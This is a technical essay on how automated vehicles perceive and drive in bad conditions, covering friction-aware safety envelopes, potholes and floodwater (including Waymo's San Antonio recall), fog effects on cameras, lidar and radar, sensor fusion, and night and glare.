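An estimate of grip is useful only if it changes how the car drives. Many planners use a formal safety model such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which calculates minimum distances from worst-case assumptions about reaction times and braking. Engineers normally fix those assumptions in advance, but values that suit dry asphalt are unsafe on ice, and using values for ice everywhere would make the car drive very slowly on dry asphalt.

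In July 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed setting the values according to the scene. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in pictures and answers in text, examines the front camera's image. It labels the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather (clear, heavy rain or dense fog), the time of day (day or night) and the amount of artificial light. A lookup table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient, μ, of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The other labels combine into a visibility score, o, between 0 and 1.

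These two numbers define an envelope of permitted braking and steering. The envelope enforces the limit on combined braking and cornering, keeps the car from drifting out of its lane, and sets a minimum gap to the vehicle in front. To get the gap, the system adds the distance the car covers while it responds to its own braking distance at the reported μ, then subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle in front. Poor visibility adds an extra margin:

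extra gap = (d₀ + τv) × (1 − o)^α

The constant d₀ sets the fixed part of the gap, and τ sets the part that grows with speed. The researchers specify an α at or below 1, so even a modest loss of visibility lengthens the gap a good deal, although they describe the increase as small. In their tests, the average gap was 24 metres on a clear day, 39 on a well-lit night and 48 on an unlit one. An ordinary controller then recalculates the driving commands 20 times a second and may issue any that the envelope allows.

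Yang and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA simulator, in 66 scenarios with three runs each. In the hardest group, the vehicle in front braked sharply to a stop. The table gives the number of runs, out of 18, in which the automated vehicle stopped at a safe distance without leaving the lane.

| Controller | Dry road, clear day | Wet road, rain at night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
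| No safety envelope | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| Language model adjusts the driving, without an envelope | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Envelope fixed at dry-road values | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| Envelope adapted to the scene | 18 | 18 | 18 |

On snow, the car with the fixed envelope kept far enough back to avoid the vehicle in front, but it braked and steered as if the road were dry and slid out of its lane. With no other vehicle present, the car completed 6 of 18 snowy runs using the fixed envelope. It completed all 18 using the adapted one because it slowed before each bend and averaged 44 km/h.

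Further runs separated the effects of grip and visibility. The vehicle completed all 18 snowy runs when it adapted only to friction, compared with 9 when it adapted only to visibility. The researchers also argue that the rainy night requires adapting to visibility, but their evidence is a difference of one run, 17 successes against 18.

All of this took place in a simulator, which made the hardest part, inferring friction from the road's appearance, easy. Snow was a texture laid over the road, and the simulator gave the tyres the μ that the lookup table assigned to snow. On a real road the same white surface might have a μ of 0.1 or 0.35, and the system has no category for ice. The model got all four labels right in 98.3 per cent of test images, but only after training on images from the same simulator, up from 42.5 per cent before. It also needs about 1.2 seconds to answer, and at 90 km/h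 a car can travel some 80 metres between the moment a snowy stretch comes into view and the moment the envelope changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to check the friction values on real surfaces.

For fog, the more important gap is in the design itself, because the visibility score only increases the car's distance from a vehicle it has already detected. If the car detects nothing ahead, no term in the envelope lowers its speed to suit the distance it can see. The assured clear distance rule would require that speed reduction. The speed formula from the table above would not be difficult to add, but it needs a visibility distance in metres, not a score.

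### Holes, ruts and water

Most things a car must avoid stick up from the road, but a pothole lies below the surface, and a camera behind the windscreen views it almost edge-on.

From 30 metres away, a camera 1.4 metres above the road sees little of the inside of a hole half a metre long and 8 cm deep. The line of sight that just clears the near edge drops only 2.3 cm by the far side, so the camera sees about the top quarter of the far wall and none of the bottom. If each pixel covers 0.03 degrees, the whole hole is between one and two rows of pixels high. It looks like a thin dark mark, much like a patch, a stain or a shadow, until the car is much closer. From 10 metres away, the hole fills about 13 rows and most of the far wall is visible, but a car at 50 km/h will reach it in 0.7 seconds.

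The same angle also limits lidar. If the sensor is 2 metres above the road and its beams are a tenth of a degree apart, neighbouring beams hit the road 9 cm apart at a range of 10 metres. At 30 metres they hit it about 80 cm apart, so a half-metre hole can fall between them.

Ruts are the shallow troughs that traffic presses into a road along the wheel paths. They may be only a centimetre or two deep and most of a metre wide, with no edge to detect. An error of a tenth of a degree in the estimate of the car's tilt shifts the apparent height of the road 30 metres ahead by 5 cm, more than the depth of such a rut. Ruts matter because they hold rain where the tyres run. At speed, a tyre may aquaplane, which means that it fails to push the water aside, starts to ride on top of it and loses most of its grip.

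Standing water is also hard to measure because it reflects more light at shallow viewing angles. A still surface reflects about 2 per cent of light when seen from directly above, but about three quarters at the angle from which the camera views a puddle 30 metres away. The image then shows an upside-down reflection of the sky or a building, and almost nothing of the road beneath. Lidar pulses tend to bounce forward off the water and never return, leaving a gap in the data that could have other causes. Some pulses bounce off the water onto a wall and then return, so the software may place the wall below the road.

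Even a system that correctly detects water may be unable to estimate its depth. People judge depth by looking at the kerb, parked cars or what happens to the car in front. A driverless car with a map of road heights could in principle calculate the depth by finding where the water's edge meets the road, provided the flood has not washed the road away.

The deeper the water, the more it lifts the car and reduces the tyres' grip. A body 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide displaces about 800 kg of water for every 10 cm it sinks, at least until water leaks in. For a two-tonne car, the first 10 cm of water above the underside therefore reduces the load on the tyres, and their grip, by about 40 per cent. A current can then push the car sideways.

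On 21 November 2026, Tesla announced version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it was sending to a first group of owners. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises better detection of potholes and "avoidance of deep standing water", but gives no detection rate, depth or test method. It also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but that figure covers driving as a whole. Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla closely, had not yet tried the new version, and wrote that the system did not recognise potholes or large bumps. Tesla's claims may turn out to be true, but the release notes provide no evidence for them. Either way, the driver still has to watch for potholes and standing water.

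### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's defect report to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it away, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports, and Waymo later recovered it. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports no injuries.

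Waymo's safety board reviewed the event on 24 April and decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, all of which Waymo estimated had the defect. According to the filing, the vehicle "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

This case is unusual among failures in bad conditions because the sensors detected the water, which was hard to see, but the vehicle responded wrongly. It slowed down, which is right for a pothole or a shallow puddle but in a flood only delays when the car begins to float.

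The right response depends on how likely it is that the water is too deep, and on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If p is the probability that the car cannot get through, it should stop when:

p × (cost of entering deep water) > (1 − p) × (cost of stopping for shallow water)

If driving into deep water is 20 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is deep exceeds about 5 per cent. Stopping is also risky, because on a fast road another vehicle may hit the stationary car from behind. This risk might explain why the defect appeared only on faster roads, though Waymo has not said so.

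A low threshold produces the opposite error. In early May, a Waymo vehicle in Austin blocked traffic at a stretch of water, though witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November after robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets. A better estimate of depth would reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

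As an interim remedy, on the day of the flood, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its vehicles from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it could restrict every vehicle at once, which no carmaker could do with privately owned cars. But the restrictions work only if Waymo predicts the flood, because they don't change how a vehicle responds to an unexpected one. Engadget reports that a Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

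The recall still needed a permanent fix. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the remedy as not supplied and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo did describe new software for another recall in June, over motorway roadworks. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that software improves the recognition of construction zones and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. There is no sign of an equivalent for floods. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still mentioned only the weather restrictions and Waymo's statement that it was working on further software safeguards. Waymo therefore probably still had no final remedy seven months after the flood.

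## Rain, fog, snow and dust

Water on the road reduces grip, while airborne water, dust and smoke shorten the sensors' range. Detection suffers in two ways, which need different remedies. Some of the light or radio waves never reach the sensor, so the information they carried is lost. Even when enough arrives to reveal a hazard, software trained mostly on clear weather can misread it.

### How fog hides a car from a camera

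Fog droplets scatter some of the light that leaves an object, so less of it arrives at the camera. They also scatter daylight from all around into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the picture. Koschmieder's law, the standard model of fog in daylight, covers both effects:

I = J·exp(−βd) + A·(1 − exp(−βd))

I is the brightness the camera records, J is the object's brightness close up, A is the brightness of the fog and d is the distance in metres. The extinction coefficient, β, measures how much light the fog removes per metre.

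Detection depends on the difference between the object and the fog behind it. Subtracting A from both sides leaves I − A = (J − A)·exp(−βd), so contrast falls exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C₀·exp(−βd)

Visibility distance, V, is the distance at which a dark object's contrast falls to 5 per cent of its value close up. Contrast falls with distance x as exp(−βx), where β is the extinction coefficient of the air, so V = ln 20 ÷ β, or about 3/β. In fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps about 22 per cent of its contrast.

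The 5 per cent threshold is a convention, and software may need more contrast. A detector that needs 20 per cent contrast would first pick out the object at about 54 metres. With a reaction time of half a second, the highest safe speed on dry asphalt would be about 86 km/h, compared with 122 km/h if the car detected the object at 100 metres.

At night, a camera may depend on the car's own headlamps, which gives it much the same problem in fog as a lidar. The light has to cross the fog twice, and droplets just ahead of the car scatter some of it back into the lens.

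### Lidar and the return trip

A laser pulse travels to the object and back, so fog multiplies the strength of its echo by exp(−2βd). The table's values are based on the assumption that fog weakens the laser beam at the same rate as visible light.

| Distance in a fog with 100 m visibility | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar echo compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
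| 75 m | 11% | 1% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The two columns measure different things, so a lidar with 5 per cent of its echo left is not necessarily more impaired than a camera with 22 per cent of its contrast left. A lidar only needs an echo that stands out from its own noise, and on a clear day nearby or reflective objects return far more light than it needs.

Even in clear air, the echo weakens with the square of the distance. If R₀ is the greatest distance at which a lidar can detect an object in clear air, its greatest distance in fog, R, satisfies:

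R·exp(βR) = R₀

*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) lists a lidar that could detect a surface reflecting 10 per cent of the light at up to 50 metres, and a surface reflecting 80 per cent at up to 120 metres. According to the formula, those ranges would fall to about 24 and 38 metres in the 100-metre fog. The lidar would detect a pedestrian in a dark coat just in time for a car travelling at 54 km/h on dry asphalt to stop.

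Three engineers at the carmaker Daimler tested four lidars in a fog chamber in France. When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars stopped detecting even a board that reflected 90 per cent of the light while it was still well under 25 metres away. The boards were wet and faced the sensors directly, so dry ones might have disappeared sooner. These were older sensors, and newer ones may start with a longer range, but fog weakens light exponentially with distance, which limits how much a stronger laser can help. Eye-safety rules also cap the laser's power, and in clear air or light fog the highest power settings tended to overload the detector.

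*Perception Simplex* (2022) uses a simpler rule to calculate that dense fog cuts lidar range a hundredfold, so a 120-metre lidar would reach only 1.2 metres. The rule is far too pessimistic, because it assumes that a lidar can't detect a pulse that has lost more light in fog than it would lose over the lidar's full range in clear air. In the French chamber, two of the lidars detected every object in the scene once visibility reached 36 metres.

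Fog also adds false echoes. Droplets close to the sensor can return more light than a car further away, and in the chamber they produced a cloud of false points around the vehicle. Many lidars record several echoes from each pulse. The last echo matched the clear-weather scene better than the strongest one, because light that gets past the droplets may still hit something solid. Software can delete the false points, but this leaves fewer points to describe the scene and may remove part of a real object.

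Fog makes lidar distance measurements less accurate. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) reports that range errors grew as visibility fell and were larger for distant and dark surfaces.

Visibility distance doesn't fully determine how fog affects a lidar. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues that engineers should use droplet sizes to calculate signal losses and false echoes. The chamber tests partly support this. At a visibility of about 13 metres, all four lidars did worse in fog with small droplets than in fog with large ones.

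### Why radar gets through

Most car radars work at about 77 GHz, with a wavelength of about 4 mm. Even the largest fog droplets, at about 0.04 mm, are a hundred times smaller, so the waves pass them almost undisturbed. Lidar light has a wavelength of about 0.001 mm, which is close to the size of the droplets or smaller, so the droplets scatter it strongly.

Raindrops are a few millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength, so they weaken its signal. At 25 mm of rain an hour, engineers expect a loss of about 10 decibels per kilometre. The signal travels 200 metres to reach a car 100 metres ahead and return, and loses about 2 decibels, so the radar still receives over 60 per cent of the power it would receive without rain.

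Radar's long wavelength limits the detail it can resolve. The narrowest beam an antenna can form, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. At a wavelength of 4 mm, a 10 cm antenna has a beam of about 0.04 radians, which is 4 metres wide at 100 metres. That is wider than a lane, so the radar may detect a stopped lorry but not whether it is in the car's path or on the shoulder.

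Bridges, signs and manhole covers also return strong radar echoes. Many driver assistance systems have ignored some stationary echoes to keep the car from braking for a bridge, but they may then also ignore a broken-down lorry. Newer imaging radars help because they measure height and separate objects more finely, but their images are still much coarser than a good lidar's. Guard rails and other vehicles can also reflect the signal and cause the radar to detect objects that do not exist.

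Dry snow lets most of the radar signal through. Wet snow blocks more of it because liquid water absorbs and reflects radio waves at these frequencies. A layer of slush over the radar can block the signal even when the air is clear.

### Rain, snow and dust compared with fog

Small droplets block much more light than the same amount of water in large drops. Fog with a tenth of a gram of water per cubic metre, in droplets 0.01 mm across, has an extinction coefficient of about 0.03 per metre and a visibility of 100 metres. Heavy rain may hold a gram per cubic metre, but if the drops are 2 mm across, visibility is about 2 kilometres. Much of the trouble in rain therefore comes from spray behind lorries, reflections on the road and drops on the sensors.

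A snowflake has a large surface for its weight, so snow reduces visibility more than rain that holds the same amount of water. A single flake can also reflect enough light for a lidar to record it as a solid point. When wind lifts fallen snow back into the air, visibility can change within a few car lengths.

Dust both scatters and absorbs light. Researchers cited by Bijelic and colleagues found that a lidar may detect the front of a dust cloud and miss the obstacle behind it. One of the four lidars in the French chamber was a version for combine harvesters, with a different lens and a tinted cover. It recorded fewer false echoes than the standard model, but its range for bright objects was 120 metres instead of 200.

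### Drops, dirt and ice on the sensor

One raindrop can blur much of a camera's picture, because the patch of glass in front of it may be only a few millimetres wide. The same drop on the windscreen hardly matters to a driver, whose eyes are well behind the glass. Mud, salt and insects have a similar effect to rain on a camera, and they do not run off.

Carmakers can do the most about this part of the loss. Ordinary wipers clear the windscreen for the cameras behind it, and outside sensors can have their own washers, air jets and heated covers. Gordon (2026) reports in *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy roads?* that Waymo's cars have custom wipers. But washer fluid runs out, slush can build up faster than a heater melts it, and cleaning a cover doesn't help a sensor detect objects through fog.

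Early driverless vehicles did poorly in bad weather. Physics Today's *Self-driving cars face a cloudy future* (2019) describes a shuttle in Denver whose sensors malfunctioned in snow and heavy rain, interrupting the service.

The most thorough public trials from those years tested driver assistance. In *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, Neumeister and Pape (2019) report closed-track tests for the US Department of Transportation. Their team sprayed water over the road, exposed the cars to falling and blowing snow, built up ice on them, put snow on the sensors and spread salt brine on the windscreen in front of the camera. The cars then had to stay in their lane or follow another vehicle, either at up to 30 mph or in a simulated traffic jam.

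Performance varied a great deal between cars, so a driver who had learned to trust one in the rain could not safely assume the same of another. One car handled rain fairly well. Behind a vehicle travelling at 20 mph, it kept a gap of about 17 metres in dry runs and 18 metres before entering the spray, and its speed and gap changed only slightly once it was in the spray. The tests are too old to describe current cars, and they did not cover driverless operation.

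### Pictures that are clear enough

A neural network learns what a car looks like from examples. If nearly all those examples show sharp, colourful cars, the network may give a faint grey one a low score even though a person could pick it out in the same picture. Better sensors are an expensive fix when the picture already contains the information.

Researchers need the same scene with and without fog to separate the two kinds of loss. For *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) used the CARLA simulator to produce 666 20-second scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog. They trained one camera-based vehicle detector on clear images and others on foggy ones. They also tried removing the fog from images with software before running a detector. The table gives the detection scores, where 1 is perfect.

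| Visibility distance | Trained on clear images | Fog removed first, best method | Trained on images with the same fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.692 | – | – |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.559 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

In the densest fog, the score of the detector trained on clear images fell by 0.420, and training on fog recovered 0.375 of that. Nearly nine-tenths of the loss in this simulation came from training without fog. The rest probably came from vehicles between 50 and 100 metres away that no longer stood out from the fog. Some scores were higher than the clear-air result, and Panwar and colleagues suggest that this is because fog hides distracting backgrounds and makes the nearer vehicles easier to find.

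Removing the fog from the pictures recovered at most half of the loss in detection. The most realistic-looking pictures did not give the best detection. A 2009 method that exaggerates contrast did as well as a modern network or better, although its pictures looked much less like the clear originals. No defogging method can restore a vehicle that has left no trace in the picture.

The detector will probably do worse in real fog, because its training and test pictures used the same formula for fog. Training one model for all weather may also be difficult. Mixing fog densities mostly helped in Panwar and colleagues' tests with lidar, but *AW-MoE* (2026) reports that a single model trained on several kinds of weather performed unstably, because improvements for one kind conflicted with those for another.

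Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied how such errors affect stopping in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026). They ran five detectors on stop signs, mostly in simulation, with a qualitative check on pictures from a real vehicle. They counted a situation as safe if the detectors' average confidence exceeded a threshold while the car still had room to stop. Fog and a low sun impaired detection the most, and detection also got worse with distance. That combination is dangerous on a wet road, where the car needs more room to stop and so has to recognise the sign earlier.

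None of these detectors was trained on foggy roads, so their failures are weak evidence of how a commercial system trained on such roads would perform. How much performance drops in fog depends on the training data, which companies rarely publish.

### Combining sensors in real weather

Sensor fusion can take place at different stages. A system may combine raw measurements, the features that neural networks extract from them, or finished lists of objects. In the simplest case, two sensors measure the distance to the same vehicle, and the system weights each measurement by its precision:

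combined distance = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measurements and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors, which need to reflect how much conditions have degraded each sensor. Suppose a camera in fog puts a car at 60 metres with an error of 10 metres, and a radar puts it at 50 metres with an error of 1 metre. The combined estimate is 50.1 metres, so the poor camera measurement has almost no effect. If the system still uses the camera's clear-weather error of 2 metres, the estimate moves to 52 metres.

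Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested this on K-Radar, a collection of drives in real rain, fog, sleet and snow. They added a camera to two existing lidar-and-radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF. In one version, the networks learned on their own how to use the pictures. In another, the software rated the reliability of each part of the picture from 0 to 1 and reduced the influence of the unreliable parts by up to 80 per cent. The scores are out of 100 and penalise both missed cars and false detections.

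| Detector | Camera's view | Lidar and radar only | Camera added | Camera weighted by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | Clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| L4DR | Partly blocked | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| L4DR | Fully blocked | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF | Clear | 68.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF | Partly blocked | 73.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF | Fully blocked | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

Both detectors performed worse with a blocked camera than with no camera, but weighting by reliability removed almost all of this harm. The software had to learn reliability from pictures that people had sorted into clear, partly blocked and fully blocked. When it learned its weights only from whether it detected cars, L4DR scored lower overall than it did with no weighting.

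Lidar remained useful in bad weather. In one of the other detectors that Park and colleagues tested, adding lidar to a camera and radar raised the overall score from 41.5 to 66.4, and the score in heavy snow from 40.4 to 49.1. Heavy snow was still hard for every combination of sensors. The system with the best overall score scored 82.0 in normal weather and 60.4 in heavy snow.

The same system scored 93.9 in fog, probably because the foggy drives had simpler traffic. Comparing sensors in the same weather is therefore more reliable than comparing scores across different kinds of weather. The test also covered only ordinary cars up to 72 metres ahead in a narrow strip of road, so a high score doesn't show that the system would detect pedestrians, or a lorry 100 metres away on a motorway.

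### What artificial weather leaves out

Driving datasets contain little real bad weather. DENSE, a well-known European dataset, took over 10,000 km of driving to collect. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) used 442 of its fog samples to check a method tested mainly on artificial rain, fog and sunlight. Researchers can't control the density of real fog, and it often coincides with changes in light and traffic. Simulators solve both problems, which is why so many studies use them.

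FogDrive is a simulation, so it can reveal only the problems built into it. It has no pedestrians or cyclists, and its formula assumes an even fog, while real fog drifts in banks. Half of its scenes take place at night, when headlamps light real fog very unevenly. Its radar data are the same in every fog, so they can't show how a radar fails. Adding the radar to a camera and lidar raised the detection score by only about 0.01 at each density, possibly because the radar faced forwards and covered less than half of the vehicles.

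AI-generated images are even harder to interpret. In *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) turned 796 photographs from a small indoor-style robot into about 350,000 images of fog, rain and other faults. One of the largest steering errors they report came from a scene labelled "slight fog". The label evidently did not correspond to a measured fog density, so the test may expose weaknesses in a lane follower but can't establish how much fog it tolerates.

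Simulated weather is good for comparing two designs and finding failures cheaply, but it is poor evidence that a car is safe in a storm, where water on the lens, spray, slippery asphalt and other drivers' mistakes occur together.

### Cameras alone or mixed sensors

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, like its other cars, use only cameras, according to Electrek (2026), a news site that is often critical of the company. In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" (Electrek, 2025). He asked which one wins if these sensors disagree with the cameras, and said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on motorways. Waymo's cars have since driven on them, and its June recall concerned motorway roadworks.

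His question is still fair, because a false radar echo can make a car brake for no reason, and the K-Radar results show that an extra sensor can make detection worse. In those results, the extra sensor was a blinded camera, and the remedy was to give it less weight. Conflict between sensors calls for careful fusion design, but it is a weak reason to leave out radar, which fog affects less than any other sensor.

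At an event held by the start-up investor Y Combinator, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued that camera-only self-driving falls short (CleanTechnica, *Waymo CEO*, 2026). He said that cameras, lidar and radar complement each other, and that having several kinds of sensor also protects against physical faults such as a leaf covering a camera, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*.

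The benefit of combining sensors depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a stopped car once in 10,000 encounters in clear air and once in 10 in thick fog, and that 1 per cent of encounters happen in thick fog. Each then misses about once in 900 encounters overall. Both would miss the same car about once in 10,000 encounters, because fog impairs both at the same time. If their failures were independent, this would happen about once in 830,000 encounters.

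A radar that misses once in 100 encounters, whatever the weather, misses about nine times as often as the lidar on average. But if it replaces the lidar, the camera and radar together miss only about once in 91,000 encounters. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that fog is the only shared cause of failure. The example still shows why a crude sensor can be worth adding, and why a second sensor that uses light gives less protection in fog than its clear-weather record suggests.

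The best reply for Tesla is that people drive with their eyes alone and slow down when they can't see. A camera-only car could also drive safely without seeing through fog, if it judged correctly how far it could see and slowed down or stopped when necessary. Cameras are also cheaper, which matters if a service needs millions of vehicles, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out. Waymo's current system has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, and the company plans to reduce the number, according to an investor news summary, *Waymo Deploys 29 Cameras, 5 Lidars for 'Superhuman' Safety*. In the same article, Tesla's head of AI argues that cameras already capture enough information and that the difficulty lies in the software. The FogDrive results give that argument some support for moderate fog, but not for vehicles beyond the visibility distance.

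Dolgov accepts cameras alone as a reasonable choice for a driver assistance product, or for roughly matching human performance. But for driverless cars meant to be much safer than people, he says weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". The two companies are therefore partly arguing about different goals.

Crash records don't show whether lidar and radar make automated cars safer. Electrek puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the car. But Tesla and Waymo differ in their software, maps, routes and years of testing as well as their sensors, and a Waymo executive, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Fortune (2025) that the industry lacks comparable safety measures. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also had lidar and radar and still had to suspend its service. To isolate the sensors' effect,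 a tester would have to drive the same car through the same fog twice, the second time with the lidar and radar switched off and with software trained to drive without them.

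## Darkness and glare

Fog reduces contrast in an image that has plenty of light. At night a camera gets too little light, and when it faces a low sun or oncoming headlamps it gets too much. A change that helps with one of these problems, such as a longer exposure, usually makes the other worse.

### Too few photons

A camera pixel in effect counts the photons, or particles of light, that reach it during an exposure. Photons arrive at random, so even a uniform surface produces slightly different counts in neighbouring pixels. Engineers call this variation shot noise, and its typical size is √N when the average count is N. With 10,000 photons per pixel the variation is 1 per cent of the average, and with 100 it is 10 per cent.

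An object only slightly brighter than the road can disappear in this noise. Software can improve its chances by pooling all the pixels that the object covers:

signal-to-noise ratio = C × √(N × n)

Here C is the object's contrast with the road, defined as it is for lane markings, and n is the number of pixels the object covers. A common rule of thumb is that reliable detection needs a ratio of about 5.

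Suppose a grey kitten, 15 cm tall and 25 cm long, is 5 per cent brighter than the tarmac behind it. At 30 metres it covers about 150 pixels in a camera whose pixels are each 0.03 degrees wide. If the headlamps give each pixel 100 photons, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6, just enough to detect the kitten. At 60 metres the kitten covers a quarter as many pixels and each pixel gets a quarter as many photons, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. In daylight, with 10,000 photons per pixel, the ratio at 60 metres would be about 31. The photon counts are invented, but the ratio falls roughly with the square of the distance for any camera that relies on headlamps.

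Brightening the picture afterwards doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise along with the signal. An exposure four times as long collects four times as many photons and doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, but it blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. If the car is turning at 20 degrees a second, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second smears the scene across 22 pixels, which is more than the length of a kitten in the image at 30 metres. Software can line up several short exposures and average them, which works better for a parked car than for a running animal.

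### Too many photons

A pixel can also saturate, which means it has reached its maximum count and extra light no longer changes the value it records. If the maximum is 10,000, a patch of road that sends 20,000 photons to one pixel and a white lorry that sends 60,000 to another both produce a value of 10,000. Later processing cannot recover the difference.

Dynamic range is the span between the brightest and the faintest light that a camera can record in the same picture, usually in decibels:

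dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀(maximum count ÷ noise floor)

The noise floor is the noise that the electronics add even in complete darkness. With a maximum of 10,000 and a noise floor of 3, the dynamic range is about 70 decibels.

A dark car inside a tunnel, near the exit, might have a brightness of 0.5 candelas per square metre, while the sunlit road outside has 5,000, a ratio of 10,000 to 1, or 80 decibels. If the camera sets its exposure so that the sunlit road just fills a pixel, the dark car produces a count of 1, which is below the noise floor. Raising the exposure until the dark car produces a count of 30 saturates everything brighter than about 170 candelas per square metre, including a lorry stopped in the sunshine.

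Car cameras therefore often combine a long exposure with a short one. A second exposure a hundredth as long adds 40 decibels, which is enough for this tunnel. The two exposures may happen at slightly different times, so a fast-moving object can appear in two places. Many LED traffic lights flicker too quickly for people to notice, and a very short exposure can fall when the lamp is off.

A low sun is harder to deal with. It fills only a small part of the picture, but its light scatters in the lens and on dirty glass and brightens much of the rest. Suppose each pixel saturates at 10,000 photons. If the road sends 1,000 photons to one pixel, a car ahead sends 1,200 to another, and scattered sunlight adds 9,500 to both, then both pixels saturate and the car looks as bright as the road.

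A footnote in NHTSA's July letter to Tesla addresses this problem, and according to OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00*, the regulator considers exposure compensation a way to deal with light that shines directly on the sensor. In the example, an exposure a tenth as long would reduce the counts to 1,050 and 1,070 photons. The pixels would no longer saturate, but the difference of 20 photons would be smaller than the shot noise of 32. A car 60 metres away covers about 2,700 pixels, so software could still detect it by pooling them if the veil were perfectly even. But real glare has streaks and bright patches, which can hide a car's outline or create false edges.

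Futurism describes a crash in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving killed an elderly pedestrian at the side of the road. In the front camera's footage, sunlight had washed out the view. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road, but a low sun can dazzle the driver and the camera at the same time.

### How far headlamps reach

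Low-beam headlamps typically reveal a pedestrian in dark clothes at 30 to 60 metres, and high beams at 100 metres or more, depending on the lamps, their aim and the clothing. The bright part of a low beam slopes down by about 1 cm per metre to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, so from a lamp 65 cm above the road it reaches only the shins of a person 30 metres ahead. Manufacturers usually aim the beam higher on the kerb side, so a pedestrian stepping off the near pavement is easier to see than one coming from the middle of the road.

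With the same half-second reaction time as before, a car that detects a pedestrian at 30 metres can stop in time from about 62 km/h on dry asphalt and 49 km/h on wet, well below the speeds calculated earlier for 60 metres. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop on dry asphalt from only 45 km/h if they see the pedestrian at 30 metres, and from 73 km/h at 60 metres. With low beams, 110 km/h is therefore too fast for an unlit road, both for a human driver and for an automated car with no other means of detecting people.

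High beams help a great deal when there is no oncoming traffic. Adaptive headlamps can keep the high beam on and dim only the part that would dazzle someone, which helps both cameras and people see.

### Sensors that do not need daylight

A lidar emits its own light and a radar its own radio waves, so both work on an unlit road. Many lidars work slightly better at night because sunlight adds stray photons to their measurements. A lidar also measures shape, so it can detect a grey kitten on tarmac of the same shade. If its beams are a tenth of a degree apart, about three rows would hit the kitten at 30 metres. At 60 metres only one or two would, and the software might discard those returns as noise. Lidar has a shorter range for people in dark clothes, which reflect less of the pulse. Radar receives only a weak echo from a small animal.

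Waymo's roughly 4,000 driverless cars run around the clock, according to Popa (2026) in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*. The sixth-generation cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Their service shows that a car with these sensors can operate without a driver in the dark, but it does not show how much each sensor contributes. The price of adding a lidar has fallen. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that the carmaker Rivian puts it at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle.

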